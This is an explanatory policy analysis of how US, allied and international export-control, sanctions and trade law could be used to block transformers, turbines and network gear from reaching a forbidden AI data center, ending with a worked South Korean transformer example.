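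The bureau could fairly easily show that a company building a forbidden data center meets this test. It can count a host government's persistent refusal to allow checks as evidence of risk, so a compute haven that shut out inspectors would make its companies easier to list. In urgent cases the bureau can tell a seller by phone that a particular shipment needs a license, as long as written notice follows within two working days. It can also stop a shipment already at sea and order the ship to return or unload it.

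**Embargoes** cover a whole country, so officials don't need evidence about the particular buyer. CustomsMobile's *Embargoes and Other Special Controls* lists the places with their own sections in part 746 of the EAR: Cuba, Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Russia and Belarus, Syria, and the occupied regions of Ukraine. These controls vary in strictness. The bureau would need to write a new section to embargo a new haven.

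All four powers apply only to goods subject to the EAR. These include American products, anything shipped from the United States, and foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value, or more than 10% if the product is going to one of a few embargoed countries. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a license for the product's destination. An ordinary transformer going to a haven that isn't under embargo would usually contain no controlled parts.

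**Foreign direct product rules** can cover foreign goods that contain no American parts, as with South Korean HBM. The broadest version applies to goods for Russian military buyers on the Entity List. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, it can cover even an ordinary product such as a desk if US technology or software anywhere on the control list was used directly to make the product or a major component of its production line.

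A rule like this would probably work better on turbines than on transformers. Turbine makers may use controlled US blade technology, while most machines in a transformer factory have no close link to anything on the US list. The bureau could try to cover any product that contains a computer chip, since it already presumes that US tools helped make every chip. A transformer maker could avoid that rule by leaving out electronic sensors, but a turbine can't run without electronic controls.

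**Emergency sanctions** are the most powerful option. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least partly from abroad. The Treasury can then freeze a target's property and forbid Americans to do business with the target. The Treasury can also threaten foreign companies and banks with the same treatment if they help the target, which is called secondary sanctions. A foreign seller that ignored the threat could lose its American customers and its access to dollars.

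| US power | What the government needs to show | Covers EAR99 goods? | Covers foreign-made goods? | Protection for humanitarian supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | A product worth controlling | Only by listing them | With enough controlled US parts | Individual licenses |
| End-use control | A forbidden use that the seller knows about | Often | With enough controlled US parts | Permitted uses need no license |
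| Entity List | Specific facts about the buyer | Often | With enough controlled US parts | Often case-by-case review of food and medicine |
| Embargo | A policy decision about a country | Usually | With enough controlled US parts | Exceptions and case-by-case review |
| Foreign direct product rule | A link to US technology or tools | In the broadest versions | Yes | Same as the control it extends |
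| Emergency sanctions | A threat from abroad | Yes | Yes, by threatening sellers and banks | Most donated food, clothing and medicine, plus Treasury licenses |

### Controlling whole customs chapters for Russia and Belarus

The US controls on Russia and Belarus are the best precedent for withholding ordinary equipment, because many of them use customs codes instead of technical thresholds. Most countries share the same six-digit codes for traded goods, so a customs officer can apply these controls without testing the goods.

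The controls on Russia started with more sensitive goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2022) required licenses for items on the control list and added two foreign direct product rules. The bureau then expanded the controls in stages. Its *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) added 1,224 customs codes, which brought in every product in chapters 84, 85 and 90 (machinery, electrical equipment and instruments). The list then had more than 2,000 entries, according to a summary by the bureau.

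Chapters 84 and 85 contain nearly everything in the example 100 MW site. Gas turbines have codes 841181 and 841182, network switches and routers have code 851762, and transformers fall under heading 8504. The chapters also include servers, switchgear, piston engines, batteries, solar panels and cooling equipment. The codes for gas turbines and network switches were also on a separate US list of "luxury goods" for Russia.

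Controlling whole chapters prevents exporters from evading the rules by giving a restricted product the code of a similar unrestricted one. Partly for this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 522 more codes and completed another 18 chapters in June 2024. Parts made or modified for a listed product also need a license, whatever their own code (Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Final Rules Implementing Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus*, 2023). Under similar controls, a haven couldn't get turbine blades by having them classified under a different code.

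The June 2024 rule also restricted some ordinary software, including programs for computer-aided design and maintenance scheduling. It covered updates too, because the bureau expected the software to work less well without them. The rule also stopped companies from using an exception for consumer electronics to send routers, switches and network cards to Russia and Belarus. The exception remained available for Cuba.

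These customs-code controls apply only to goods subject to the EAR, which leaves a large gap: they don't stop a Chinese factory from selling Russia a Chinese transformer. The United States relied on its allies to close part of the gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, 37 allies and partners adopted substantially similar controls. In return, the bureau exempted exports from those countries from many of its rules on foreign-made goods.

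Controls on particular Russian military buyers go further. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) noted that sellers could no longer legally send these buyers even pencils and toothbrushes, and that the ban applied to some goods made abroad. A coalition could impose the same kind of ban on the company running a forbidden data center without restricting supplies to the rest of the country.

### Exemptions for civilians

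The Bureau of Industry and Security refuses most applications to supply industrial goods to Russia and Belarus. It considers some applications case by case, including those for health, safety, humanitarian needs and flight safety. The bureau's *Best Practices for License Applications for Medical-related Items* explains that it does this because the Russian and Belarusian people aren't the target of the restrictions.

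This protects a shipment of medical scanners better than it protects a hospital's electricity supply. Officials reviewing these applications consider whether a sale would benefit the government or the defense sector. A state-owned utility belongs to the government, and its transformers supply ministries and arms factories as well as hospitals. An AI agreement would need a clearer exemption for electricity.

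The bureau has made special arrangements for a single large customer, Belarus's airline Belavia. According to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025), officials generally consider applications case by case to check that parts are for Belavia's passenger aircraft and unlikely to go elsewhere. A coalition could treat a haven's electric utility similarly. Checking a utility would be harder, though, because it could still send electricity from a properly installed transformer to a data center.

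### Diversion through third countries

Russia kept getting many restricted goods through companies in other countries. In June 2024 the bureau listed three Chinese companies that had obtained parts, some of them American, for the Shahed drones that Russia uses in Ukraine. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full controls.

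Many of the middlemen are shell companies with no employees or offices. Their owners can close one as soon as the Bureau of Industry and Security lists it and open another the next day. The bureau responded by listing eight addresses in China without naming any company, so anyone using those addresses needed a license for many goods. Two months later, in another rule, the bureau extended one of its foreign direct product rules to foreign procurement networks that supply Russia.

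The threat of secondary sanctions seems to have worked better than listing individual companies. A bank that does business in America has far more to lose than a shell company. In December 2023, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey and China then started delaying or refusing payments from Russia, including some for ordinary civilian goods.

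Most of this evidence concerns electronics, which smugglers can pack into ordinary boxes. It applies well to transceivers and switches but much less to a 200-ton transformer. Large goods can be diverted too, as the Siemens turbines in Crimea showed, but a trader can't quickly re-export something that large through three countries under three names.

### Regulating how a data center is used

The November 2026 US rule on remote access comes closer to what an AI agreement would need, because whether it applies depends partly on what a data center does. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import the best AI chips could therefore use them in another country's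 data center.

Exporters now need a license for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. The same applies if the data center's customers have an ultimate parent company based there. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

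"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 15 days, so a strict agreement would need a much lower threshold.

Several features of the rule would help a coalition. Morrison Foerster explains that operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among linked data centers. The control also applies if a data center changes its use after the chips arrive, even if the current owner wasn't involved in the original sale. Sellers can't avoid the control by building covered American chips into a foreign product, because the usual 25% allowance for American content doesn't apply.

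Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. These threats give governments a reason to police their own data centers.

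But the rule covers chips and related products, software and technology, so it wouldn't stop anyone from supplying a transformer. A coalition could write a similar rule for power and network equipment, requiring a license whenever the seller knows the goods are for an undeclared data center above a certain size. The size limit would have to be set in megawatts, since a transformer maker can't count the chips at a site.

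Such a rule would also need to drop the test based on where customers are headquartered, because the current test would not cover a haven outside Country Group D:5 that used its data center only for its own research.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can try to buy through subsidiaries that aren't on it. The Affiliates Rule, published by the bureau on September 30, 2025, would extend the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. The Treasury already applies a similar test in its sanctions. A similar rule would save a coalition's officials from having to find and list every subsidiary of a data center company.

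The rule was in force for six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025. The bureau has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China.

China made a matching concession. It banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 US entities in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension by two months from November 10. Exporters must still apply for licenses but can now get them.

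Both governments have treated these controls as negotiable. Scher and colleagues' proposed coalition would depend on the same two governments to keep their controls in place. Treating the controls as negotiable would be dangerous for an AI agreement, because a haven might expect the coalition to lift its restrictions in exchange for something unrelated, such as cheaper oil or a military base.

### Powers in other supplier countries

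Havens could buy most power equipment without using American suppliers, so the laws of other countries matter at least as much.

**The European Union** has a common list of dual-use goods under Regulation 2021/821. Exporters also need a license for unlisted goods if they know, or the authorities warn them, that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A member state can also restrict unlisted dual-use goods on public security or human rights grounds, and other members can then apply its restrictions to their own exporters. Germany could try to use this power to restrict a turbine export, but it would have to argue that the turbine is dual-use.

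EU sanctions can cover any product, and those on Russia restrict long lists of industrial goods by customs code. All 27 governments have to agree to new sanctions, so one government friendly to a haven could block them. To limit diversion, the EU requires exporters of some sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. Since 2023 it has also been able to restrict sales of particular goods to a third country that keeps letting them through to Russia.

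**Japan** can restrict exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Like most countries, it requires licenses to export unlisted goods that might help make weapons. The act also lets the government require approval for exports to fulfill a treaty or contribute to international peace efforts, so an AI treaty could give Japan grounds to restrict turbines without classifying them as weapons technology.

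**South Korea** requires a "situational license" for unlisted goods that are likely to end up in weapons. For Russia and Belarus, it has extended this requirement well beyond obvious weapons parts. In April 2023 it increased the number of products needing such a license from 57 to 798, identifying them by customs code.

**China's** 2020 Export Control Law lets officials put temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years, ban exports to particular buyers, and require a license when unlisted goods might endanger national security. China could easily withhold transformers or transceivers. If China stayed outside the coalition, its laws could work against the agreement, because it can punish companies that comply with foreign sanctions it considers discriminatory.

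### Trade law and the security exception

A haven that belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) could argue that the coalition's restrictions were illegal. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another, except through taxes and duties. It allows temporary restrictions for critical shortages of essential products. A country short of transformers might invoke this exception, but it would be a poor defense for refusing one customer while supplying everyone else.

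The coalition would more likely rely on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. These include a war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The second could apply if the haven's army used the data center.

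The United States has long maintained that each government can decide for itself when the WTO's security exception applies, but the organization's panels disagree. In 2019 a panel ruled for Russia in a case about its restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel also held that panels can judge whether an emergency exists, and described one as a situation of armed conflict, heightened tension or serious instability. In an emergency, a government must state its security interests in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly related to them.

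Later panels were stricter about what counts as an emergency. In 2022, they rejected the US argument that worldwide overproduction of steel justified its tariffs, and found that tensions over Hong Kong weren't serious enough to justify US labeling rules for Hong Kong products. The United States appealed both rulings.

A coalition might therefore have a weak case if it acted early. If neither side had made threats, a panel could see a dispute over a half-built data center as an ordinary commercial one. The case would be stronger after the coalition had publicly treated the site as a danger to human survival and broken off relations with the haven, but the transformers might already have arrived by then.

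Losing a WTO case would do the coalition little harm in the short run. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can usually block a ruling by appealing it. China filed a complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, but the case never reached a panel. However, the EU, Japan and China have agreed to a substitute appeals process, so they couldn't use this tactic against a haven that had also joined it.

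WTO members could also approve the restrictions in advance by granting a waiver, normally by consensus and otherwise by a three-quarters vote. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, which bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the agreement to keep rebel groups from selling the stones. A waiver for an AI agreement would need broad support, but unlike a court case, it would settle the legal question before anyone canceled an order.

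### What a Security Council resolution would add

A UN Security Council resolution could require every country to withhold equipment from a haven. The Council would first have to find a threat to international peace. Article 41 of the UN Charter would then let it order partial or complete trade bans. The Charter overrides other treaties, and GATT has a separate exception for duties under the Charter. Many countries have laws that let them carry out such resolutions without passing a new law each time.

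The UN Security Council has already banned sales of this kind of equipment to North Korea. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017 after a North Korean missile test, covers all industrial machinery in customs chapters 84 and 85, including transformers, gas turbines and switches. A committee can approve exemptions case by case.

A Security Council resolution is hard to pass because it needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A coalition led by the United States and China would avoid two possible vetoes, but Russia could still use its own to protect a haven. Even an existing resolution can lose much of its force, as happened in March 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

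### Stopping a South Korean transformer

Suppose a haven's national utility has ordered a 110 MVA transformer from a South Korean factory. The haven belongs to the WTO, is under no embargo and isn't in Country Group D:5. Intelligence agencies have learned that the transformer will supply power to a forbidden data center.

Existing law would probably allow the sale. The transformer isn't on South Korea's list of strategic goods, and nobody suspects that it will help make weapons. US export rules don't apply, because the unit was made abroad and has no controlled American parts. Adding the utility to the Entity List would keep it from buying an American transformer but wouldn't block this sale.

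If South Korea had joined the coalition, it could stop the sale as follows:

1. The National Assembly approves the AI agreement, which then has the force of domestic law. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict exports when a treaty on international peace and security requires it, so the agreement should state explicitly that it is one.
2. Coalition members share their evidence with the ministry. The factory's own design records, which name the substation, may support it.
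3. The ministry issues a notice requiring a license to send the haven anything under code 850423, which covers liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA. It promises quick approval for replacements at hospitals and existing city substations.
4. The ministry refuses this license, and customs officers reject any export declaration for the transformer without one.
5. The ministry requires licenses for sales to neighboring countries too, unless the maker's own staff deliver and install the unit. Otherwise the utility could have a trader next door buy it.
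6. The government decides who pays the factory. The contract may excuse it from delivering if it can't get an export license, but it would still have a custom-built transformer that few other buyers could use.

A standard transformer takes at least a year to make, so the ministry could finish its work while the factory was still building it. The haven could complain to the WTO, but the dispute would probably last longer than the construction of the data center.

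If South Korea stayed out of the coalition, the United States would have to pressure the manufacturer. The president could declare an emergency and threaten to sanction the company if it delivered the order. South Korean transformer makers sell so much in the United States that one would almost certainly give up a single order to keep that business. But American utilities depend heavily on imported transformers, so carrying out the threat would make them wait even longer for new ones.
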